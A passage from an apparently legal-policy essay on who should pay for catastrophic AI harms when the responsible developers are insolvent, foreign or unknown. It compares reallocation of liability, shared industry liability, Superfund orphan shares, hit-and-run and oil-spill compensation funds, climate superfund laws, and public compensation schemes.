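Supporters of reallocation can argue that several liability rewards developers for keeping little money in the business, dissolving, or moving beyond the reach of the courts. A developer that does this avoids its share, and no other company has reason to object.

But a developer that escapes liability saves more under reallocation than under several liability. Suppose A puts its model into a subsidiary with $2 billion, and the victims cannot recover from the parent. After the $100 billion catastrophe, A's group saves $33 billion under several liability and $61 billion under reallocation. Under reallocation, B must cover the amount the subsidiary cannot pay, so B's bill rises from $36 billion to $97 billion.

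Klee and Kornhauser (2007), in *Comparisons of the Incentive for Insolvency under Different Legal Regimes*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of hazardous waste in which firms choose how much capital to put at risk. For a given amount of funding, joint and several liability led firms to go bankrupt more often and create more waste than several liability did, so the public paid for more of the cleanup. But firms facing larger liabilities also raised less money and were therefore smaller, which could reduce total waste.

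An AI developer might likewise respond to reallocation by staying small, but training a leading model takes a lot of money. A large laboratory could more easily isolate a risky release in a subsidiary. Requiring developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance would address this more directly than either rule for missing shares. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can also keep out companies with little money whose activities would be worthwhile.

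Moving abroad affects a developer's incentives differently from running out of money, although the two often look alike to victims. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes defendants who disappear from those who cannot pay. Suppose a wealthy developer moves abroad and leaves victims a one-in-four chance of collecting. It expects to pay $5 billion on a $20 billion liability and $10 billion on a $40 billion one, so it still has some reason to limit the damage. A developer at home with only $5 billion loses all of it in both cases, so liability gives it no reason to prefer the smaller harm.

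Relocation is also less attractive than the argument assumes. A developer that moves its offices but keeps selling to Americans may still be subject to American courts. To escape them completely, it would have to give up its American assets and perhaps many of its American customers. Those losses could easily exceed the few hundred million dollars a year that A would save in the example.

### Policing partners, customers and releases

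Reallocation could also improve safety by giving solvent developers a reason to supervise those whose shares they might have to pay. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, notes that the rule can make one wrongdoer the insurer of another. Like an insurer, a developer could inspect a company before licensing a model to it, demand proof that it can pay damages, and end its access if it ignores safety rules.

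This works only if the developer has some power over the other party. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* (2026) reports that economists generally favor joint and several liability when one party is well placed to monitor the others, such as a main contractor overseeing subcontractors. Proportionate liability may be better when the parties act independently. By that test, reallocation suits a developer and the companies that build on its model through a paid interface, but not A and a rival laboratory in Beijing, because A cannot inspect the laboratory's models or stop it from releasing them.

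The death-rate study gives some reason to doubt how much developers would police others, even when they can. Deaths fell when joint liability was limited. If wealthy defendants had been supervising everyone else effectively, the limits should have weakened that supervision and caused more deaths. But many of the accidents involved small businesses and property owners, who may have had less control over one another than a developer has over a customer that needs its permission to use a model.

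Supervision can also have drawbacks. A developer worried about having to cover others' unpaid shares might refuse to deal with even careful startups because they have little money. It might also avoid investigating dangers. Ramakrishnan warns that companies sometimes have reason not to investigate, because the results could help victims prove that the company knew about a danger. Larger potential liability would strengthen that incentive.

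Reallocation could have its greatest effect on the decision to release a model's weights, which is the developer's last chance to control who uses the model. In the earlier example of the altered model, the releaser had 20 percent of the responsibility and was the only party that could pay. With *m* and *S* both at 0.20, full reallocation would make the releaser pay the whole loss, five times its own share. If the attack could not have happened without the release, withholding the weights would have prevented the whole loss, so making the developer pay all of it gives the right incentive.

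The incentive becomes too strong when an attacker could easily use another model. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model within a year and a half. Once they do, withholding a similar American model may prevent few attacks. But under reallocation, a developer that released one would still owe damages for all the harm from any attack that used it. The alternative to the ARCH Act described earlier, which requires proof that the release was careless, would reduce this problem.

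## Paying the share that no responsible developer covers

Suppose again that investigators trace the $100 billion worm to a Chinese laboratory's weights, which an anonymous person had altered. The victims can collect from neither the person nor the laboratory, and no other developer is liable, so reallocating the unpaid shares cannot help. The loss could still fall on developers that had no part in the harm, a fund built up through a levy, the treasury, or the victims and their insurers. If no legislature chooses among these, most of the loss stays with the victims.

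### Billing the rest of the industry

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages, all the others should pay the rest. This differs from reallocation because the firms that pay need not share any responsibility for the harm. Ordinary law would still determine whether the first firm is liable.

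The model for covering this share is the state insurance guaranty association. When an American insurer becomes insolvent, the association in each state pays the claims of the insurer's policyholders there, up to a limit, and raises the money from the other insurers doing business in that state. An insurer that refuses to contribute can lose its license.

Friedman would divide the damages that the responsible developer cannot pay among the other firms according to how risky each one is, using a formula based on inputs such as computing power, number of parameters and revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, similarly charges banks according to measures of risk. Suppose developer C causes a $100 billion catastrophe and can pay only $10 billion, leaving $90 billion. If the formula assigns 50 percent of the remaining industry's risk to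 A, 30 percent to B and 20 percent to D, a Chinese laboratory, then A owes $45 billion, B owes $27 billion and D owes $18 billion.

The formula is meant to reward safety, but these inputs mostly measure size. A developer that spent a year making its model refuse dangerous requests would have the same number of parameters and perhaps the same revenue, so its bill would not fall. The same problem arises when courts measure shares of liability by sales. Friedman warns that safety rules based on a fixed parameter count can go out of date as smaller models become dangerous, and the formula would have the same weakness. Test results would be a better input, although developers would have a reason to dispute every test.

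The proposal's main attraction is that it would give firms a financial reason to watch one another. They could agree on safety practices and outside audits, and share tools for detecting dangerous behavior. At present, a firm that develops such a tool may struggle to profit from it because competitors can copy it, but under shared liability the firm would benefit when competitors used it. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove doubt about whether rivals may cooperate in this way.

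The firms could also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large American law firms do. The mutual could charge riskier members more and offer fuller coverage only to those that adopted extra safety measures.

An obvious objection is moral hazard, because a firm may take more risks if it expects its competitors to pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the others pay nothing until the firm that caused the catastrophe has paid all it can. That firm would lose as much as it does now, so the scheme would give it little new reason to be careless.

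Friedman would consider a lower threshold if bankrupting the firm might do more harm than good, for example because the firm was close to a safety breakthrough or a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. The trigger could then be a judgment above a fixed sum, a percentage of what the firm could pay, or a decision by a public authority. To preserve the incentive to take care, the other firms' payments could be loans to the rescued firm, and the government could deny that firm grants and legal safe harbors.

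The last part of the reply is that moral hazard already exists, because a firm that cannot pay for a catastrophe leaves the rest of the cost to victims. Friedman would move that cost to competitors, who are better able than victims to reduce the risk. This is persuasive for American laboratories that can inspect one another's safety work, but less so if there are many members, since each may leave the monitoring to the others.

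Like reallocation, the proposal could start a chain of bankruptcies. State guaranty associations reduce this danger by limiting what an insurer pays in one year, commonly to 2 percent or less of its premiums in the state. If A and B had combined revenue of $150 billion a year and the law limited their payments to 2 percent of it, they would pay $3 billion a year and take 24 years to pay their $72 billion.

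### If the developer is foreign or unknown

Friedman's proposal works best for an insolvent American firm. It applies only after a court has held a firm liable, so it would not cover a catastrophe caused by an unknown developer. If the victims could show only that one of five models wrote the worm, they would first need a doctrine such as market-share liability to hold any developer liable.

Neither the Lawfare article nor *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman's shorter account of the proposal, settles whether other firms would pay for a catastrophe caused by a foreign developer outside the scheme. The shorter article leaves the definitions of membership and qualifying events as further design questions. A guaranty association covers the policyholders of its own members, which suggests that harm caused by outsiders would not be covered. But a rule covering any "frontier AI firm" could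 include Moonshot wherever it kept its assets.

The exhaustion threshold is also a problem when a developer can pay but refuses. A wealthy laboratory in Beijing that ignores a $20 billion judgment has not exhausted its ability to pay, so the threshold, read literally, would protect the other developers for as long as the laboratory stayed solvent. An unpaid judgment would be a better trigger. The victims could obtain a default judgment, try to collect for a fixed period, and then claim from the other firms.

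The same problem arises if D is a member but refuses to pay its $18 billion assessment. The law could leave the victims without that money, or divide the $18 billion between A and B in proportion to their risk, which would raise A's bill to $56.25 billion and B's to $33.75 billion. The threat of losing a license pushes insurers to pay because they want to keep selling policies in the state, but a laboratory that only posts free weights has no American sales to lose.

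As under reallocation, A and B could not police such a laboratory. A legislature might still make them pay because they have money and profit from the same technology, but it could not justify the charge as a way to encourage peer monitoring.

### Orphan shares under Superfund

The United States has dealt with missing polluters since 1980 under the Superfund law, which funds the cleanup of hazardous waste. Owners and operators of a contaminated site, and companies that sent waste there, are strictly liable, usually jointly and severally. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the part of the cleanup costs attributable to an insolvent or defunct company an orphan share.

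The solvent companies usually pay first. In *Pinal Creek Group v. Newmont Mining* (1997), the Ninth Circuit explained that courts divide orphan shares fairly among all liable parties, including a company that has paid for the cleanup and is seeking contribution. Since 1996, the EPA has offered to forgive part of what settling companies would otherwise owe the government, up to the lowest of three amounts: the orphan share, the EPA's unpaid past costs plus its future costs of supervising the work, or a quarter of the projected cleanup cost.

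Suppose a cleanup will cost $40 million, the orphan share is $16 million, and the EPA's past and supervision costs total $7 million. The EPA can give up at most the smallest of three amounts, which are the orphan share, a quarter of the cleanup cost ($10 million), and its own costs. Its limit here is therefore $7 million, and the settling companies pay the other $9 million of the orphan share.

This relief does not cover every missing polluter. The EPA's definition of an orphan share excludes waste that nobody can attribute to a particular company, and the gap between what a struggling company owes and what it can pay. Under the same definition, a dissolved startup's share of liability for the worm would count as an orphan share, but an anonymous modifier's would not.

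If no solvent company is liable, the EPA can pay for the cleanup from a trust fund, and the state generally contributes 10 percent of construction costs. Taxes on oil, chemicals and corporate income supplied much of the fund until they lapsed at the end of 1995. The treasury then paid most of the cost until Congress restored the chemical and oil taxes in 2021 and 2022. Spending at each site has no fixed limit except the money available in the fund. The fund does not compensate people for illness or lost income.

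The treasury can also end up paying when a court can separate a solvent company's share of the harm from the rest. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), a chemical distributor in Arvin, California, had gone out of business, leaving contaminated soil and groundwater. By 1998, the state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million on the site. Two railroads had owned a small part of the land. The trial judge estimated their share at 6 percent, based on the area of their land, how long the distributor had leased it and which chemicals had spilled there. He then raised it to 9 percent to allow for error. The Supreme Court upheld that figure and held that Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals, was not liable, so the governments bore the other 91 percent.

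Superfund does not exempt foreign polluters. Teck, a Canadian company, discharged smelter waste into the Columbia River a few miles north of the border. The Ninth Circuit held that Superfund applied because the waste had come to rest in Washington State, and in 2018 it upheld an award of more than $8 million to the Colville tribes. But Teck took part in the litigation. If a foreign company refuses to pay, refusal alone does not make its share an orphan share, because the company is neither insolvent nor defunct.

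### Hit-and-run drivers

Funds for victims of unidentified drivers address anonymity more directly. British motor insurers must belong to the Motor Insurers' Bureau and fund it through a levy. The bureau compensates people injured by untraced drivers and pays court judgments that uninsured drivers leave unpaid. It does not cap compensation for injuries, but compulsory cover for property damage is limited to £1.2 million per accident.

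*Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019) shows why such a fund must be able to pay without a judgment. Bianca Cameron was injured when another car hit hers and its driver left. She had the registration number, but the registered keeper refused to name the driver, and the insurer believed that its policyholder was fictitious. Cameron tried to sue the unnamed driver so that the insurer would have to satisfy the judgment. The UK Supreme Court held that she could not, because she could not serve the claim on someone who was anonymous and impossible to locate. Victims in her position could instead apply to the bureau. An AI fund that required a judgment against the modifier would be unable to pay victims when the modifier was anonymous and could not be found.

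These funds have to guard against invented claims, since no defendant will appear to contradict them. When nobody identifies the vehicle, the British bureau generally pays for property damage only if the accident also caused a significant injury. New York's Motor Vehicle Accident Indemnification Corporation, which insurers also finance, normally pays at most $25,000 for one person's injuries or $50,000 for a death. It requires physical contact with the unidentified vehicle. For AI, the equivalent of physical contact could be forensic evidence that a model wrote the code. Without such a test, victims of ordinary computer crime would have reason to blame an unknown model.

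Foreign drivers are easier to cover because national insurance bureaus guarantee payment to one another. If a visiting car from another participating country causes an accident in Britain, the British bureau can compensate the victim and recover the money from the foreign insurer or, failing that, the foreign bureau. A similar arrangement for AI would need China's agreement and a Chinese organization willing to reimburse American victims.

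Compensation for hit-and-run accidents is also much easier to finance. The accidents are frequent and individually small, so insurers can predict next year's total and set the levy to match it. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion AI catastrophe, a levy of $1 billion a year would match the average loss. But if the catastrophe happened after ten years, the fund would hold only about $10 billion plus interest. It would need to borrow the rest and repay the loan from later levies.

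### Oil from an unknown ship

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which cover tanker spills, come closest to solving all three problems. A tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a cap based on the ship's size and must carry insurance that victims can claim against directly. If the owner and insurer cannot pay, or the damage exceeds the cap, the 1992 Fund pays the rest up to its own limit. Its money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year, and each contributes in proportion to the amount it receives.

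The fund also pays when nobody can identify the ship, provided the claimant proves the oil came from a tanker. In February 2021, tar washed up along much of Israel's coast. That July, the fund's governing body decided it could treat the pollution as a spill from an unknown tanker and compensate those affected.

The international oil spill fund collects from companies that receive oil in member countries, so it does not have to collect from the country where the ship is registered. A similar AI fund would charge companies that use or host large amounts of AI in the United States. An American cloud company would pay the same levy for running a Chinese model such as Kimi as for running a domestic one. People who run downloaded weights on their own machines would not pay, but the fund could still compensate anyone they harmed.

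The weakness is that, for most member countries, the owner and the fund together pay no more than 203 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund currency unit) per spill, a little under $300 million. Countries that have joined a supplementary fund can claim up to 750 million units, or roughly $1 billion.

When the tanker *Prestige* broke apart off Spain in November 2002, compensation was limited to about €171.5 million. The fund at first paid only 15 percent of each established claim so that it could pay something to every claimant. Spanish courts later put the damage at about €1.6 billion, more than nine times the limit. The supplementary fund did not yet exist, and even its $1 billion would not have covered the damage.

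| Scheme | Who pays | Unknown wrongdoer | Insolvent wrongdoer | Foreign wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund | Liable companies, then a fund supplied by taxes and the treasury | Usually the solvent companies; the fund if there are none | The solvent companies, with some relief if they settle | Liable if the waste reaches the United States and a court has jurisdiction |
| British drivers' fund | Motor insurers | The fund | The fund, if the driver was uninsured | The fund can recover from the foreign insurer or bureau |
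| Oil spill funds | Shipowner and insurer, then companies receiving oil | The fund, if the oil came from a tanker | The fund | The ship's insurer, then the fund |

### When the law fixes the total

New York and Vermont have passed laws to charge fossil fuel companies for the cost of adapting to climate change. Like an AI catastrophe, climate change has many contributors, some of whom no state court can reach. The two laws treat those absent contributors differently because their formulas differ by a few words.

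New York's law sets the amount to recover at $75 billion (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2025). It defines a responsible party as a company whose extraction or refining of fossil fuels from 2000 through 2024 accounts for more than a billion tons of emissions worldwide. It excludes any company without enough contact with New York to satisfy due process.

The formula in *The climate change adaptation cost recovery program* (2025) then divides the $75 billion among the responsible parties in proportion to each one's emissions above a threshold of one billion tons. Suppose company X is responsible for 11 billion tons, and companies Y and Z for 6 billion each, so they exceed the threshold by 10, 5 and 5 billion tons. If New York can reach all three, X owes $37.5 billion and the others owe $18.75 billion each. If Z has no contact with New York, it drops out of the calculation, so X owes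 $50 billion and Y owes $25 billion. X and Y therefore pay Z's entire share, as well as the shares of all emitters below the threshold.

If Z has enough contact with the state but goes bankrupt, however, it remains a responsible party, and its $18.75 billion stays in the calculation. The law makes Z's unpaid installments due the day before it files for bankruptcy and holds companies under common control liable for one another's bills. But no clause shifts an uncollectible bill to X and Y, even though payments under the law should total $75 billion, so the state would probably bear the loss. That risk is considerable because the state can let companies spread up to 92 percent of their payments over 24 years.

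Vermont's original law left the state to cover more of the absent companies' shares. The law compared each company's emissions with all emissions from fossil fuels extracted or refined during the covered period (Vermont General Assembly, *Definitions*). Removing Z from the companies Vermont could bill would not have changed that total, so X and Y would have owed no more.

The legislature amended this wording in June 2025. The current text, in *Liability of responsible parties*, compares a company's share with "the aggregate applicable shares of covered greenhouse gas emissions". It omits New York's phrase "of all responsible parties", so the more natural reading is that absent companies still count. The draft in *Climate Superfund* (Coster, 2025) supports this reading, because it moves the reference to the covered period into the definition of emissions, which looks like tidying the wording.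 Iarrapino (2025), in an explainer on funding Vermont's damages assessment, also describes the state as first identifying the world's largest emitters and then deciding which of them it can charge.

Vermont has not fixed a total either. Its state treasurer must estimate the cost by January 15, 2027, according to the Vermont General Assembly's *State Treasurer report on the cost to Vermont*. New York's formula moves absent companies' shares onto reachable ones because it divides the whole total among the reachable companies alone. An AI levy with a fixed total would still leave absent laboratories' shares to the treasury if it counted those laboratories in the division.

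Courts have blocked New York's law. In *West Virginia v. James*, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes of the Northern District of New York ruled on August 31, 2026, that federal law overrides it, because the Clean Air Act does not authorize a state to demand compensation for emissions around the world. She added that demands on foreign producers would intrude on foreign affairs. On September 23, according to the law blog Gravel2Gavel, Judge Kevin Castel of the Southern District of New York declared the law unconstitutional and permanently barred state officials from enforcing it.

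New York is appealing both rulings (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan*, 2026). Two challenges to Vermont's law were argued in March 2026 and were still undecided in early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act*. In one, the U.S. Department of Justice makes the same argument about foreign affairs. The Supreme Court scheduled argument for October 5 in *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a related case that could affect all of these laws (Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues, *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act*, 2026).

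Much of Sannes's reasoning would not apply to AI, because federal judges, not states, have long made the law on interstate pollution, whereas claims for damage by a computer worm ordinarily arise under state law. The foreign affairs ruling is a greater concern for a state that wants to bill Chinese laboratories. If the state exempted foreign companies in response but kept New York's formula, American developers would pay the foreign companies' shares as well as their own.

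### The treasury and the victims' insurers

Without a permanent scheme, some victims would turn first to their own insurance. The NotPetya worm of 2017, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, who argued that their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers the next year.

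Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required many cyber policies to exclude severe state-backed attacks. Policyholders could still be paid if the attacker is unknown, because an insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. But many households and small businesses have no cyber insurance, and a $1 million policy would cover at most 2% of a hospital's $50 million loss.

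Governments often compensate victims after a disaster. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a fund for the injured and the families of those killed. The hijackers were dead, and Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance. Families who accepted payment gave up most rights to sue. The fund had no overall cap and paid about $7 billion of public money for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries. About 97 percent of the eligible families of the dead took part.

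The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund was fast and generous, but victims of other disasters cannot count on similar compensation. Congress had created nothing comparable for the families of the 168 people killed in the Oklahoma City bombing six years earlier. Improvised programs can also distribute money badly. After Hurricane Katrina, Louisiana's Road Home program gave homeowners grants of up to $150,000, based on the lower of a house's value before the storm and the cost of its damage. Two families with the same repair bill could therefore receive very different sums if one lived in a poorer neighborhood, where houses were worth less. The program changed some of its rules after a lawsuit alleged racial discrimination.

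A permanent public scheme could set the rules before anyone knew who the victims were. The EU's product liability directive already allows, but does not require, such national schemes when no liable company can pay. Trout proposes combining public money with private insurance. Frontier developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic harm up to a cap, and would have to insure that liability. The government would reinsure or cover losses too large for insurers, as it does in different forms for terrorism and nuclear accidents.

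The cap would be well above what a developer could pay alone, so compulsory insurance would increase the money available to victims. Trout doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects they would mainly scale back their work instead. The arrangement is sensible for developers that insure, but exclusive liability means that victims cannot sue a deployer or distributor instead of the developer. If an uninsured foreign laboratory's model caused the harm, victims could be worse off unless the public scheme also covered that case.

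### Losses in the trillions

Every private payer is limited in how much it can cover. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that AI could help someone release a worse virus. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act begins with a finding that a catastrophe could be too large for any victim or deployer to absorb or insure. A loss in the trillions would also be too large for the developers the bill makes liable.

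Anthropic's $131 billion on hand would cover less than 1 percent of $16 trillion. American property and casualty insurers have roughly $1.1 trillion in capital beyond what they expect to pay in claims, but that money backs every other policy they have sold. Even if a court could take all of it, more than $14 trillion would remain unpaid. Shared residual liability would bankrupt the industry without reducing that shortfall much, and the amounts that the oil and drivers' funds pay would cover very little of it.

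The treasury can borrow far more than any company, and it can pay without first finding a wrongdoer. During the pandemic, Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for relief. But this money mainly supported incomes, businesses and public services, and did not compensate people for their losses from COVID. Much of the $16 trillion estimate represents deaths and lasting illness, which relief payments cannot undo.

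Full compensation for a loss of that size would cost about half of the country's annual output, and most of the victims would be among the taxpayers funding it. The government could spread the loss across the population and over several decades, but it would still have to decide whose losses to leave unpaid. It could, for instance, pay for medical care and basic income before covering lost business profits or damaged investments.
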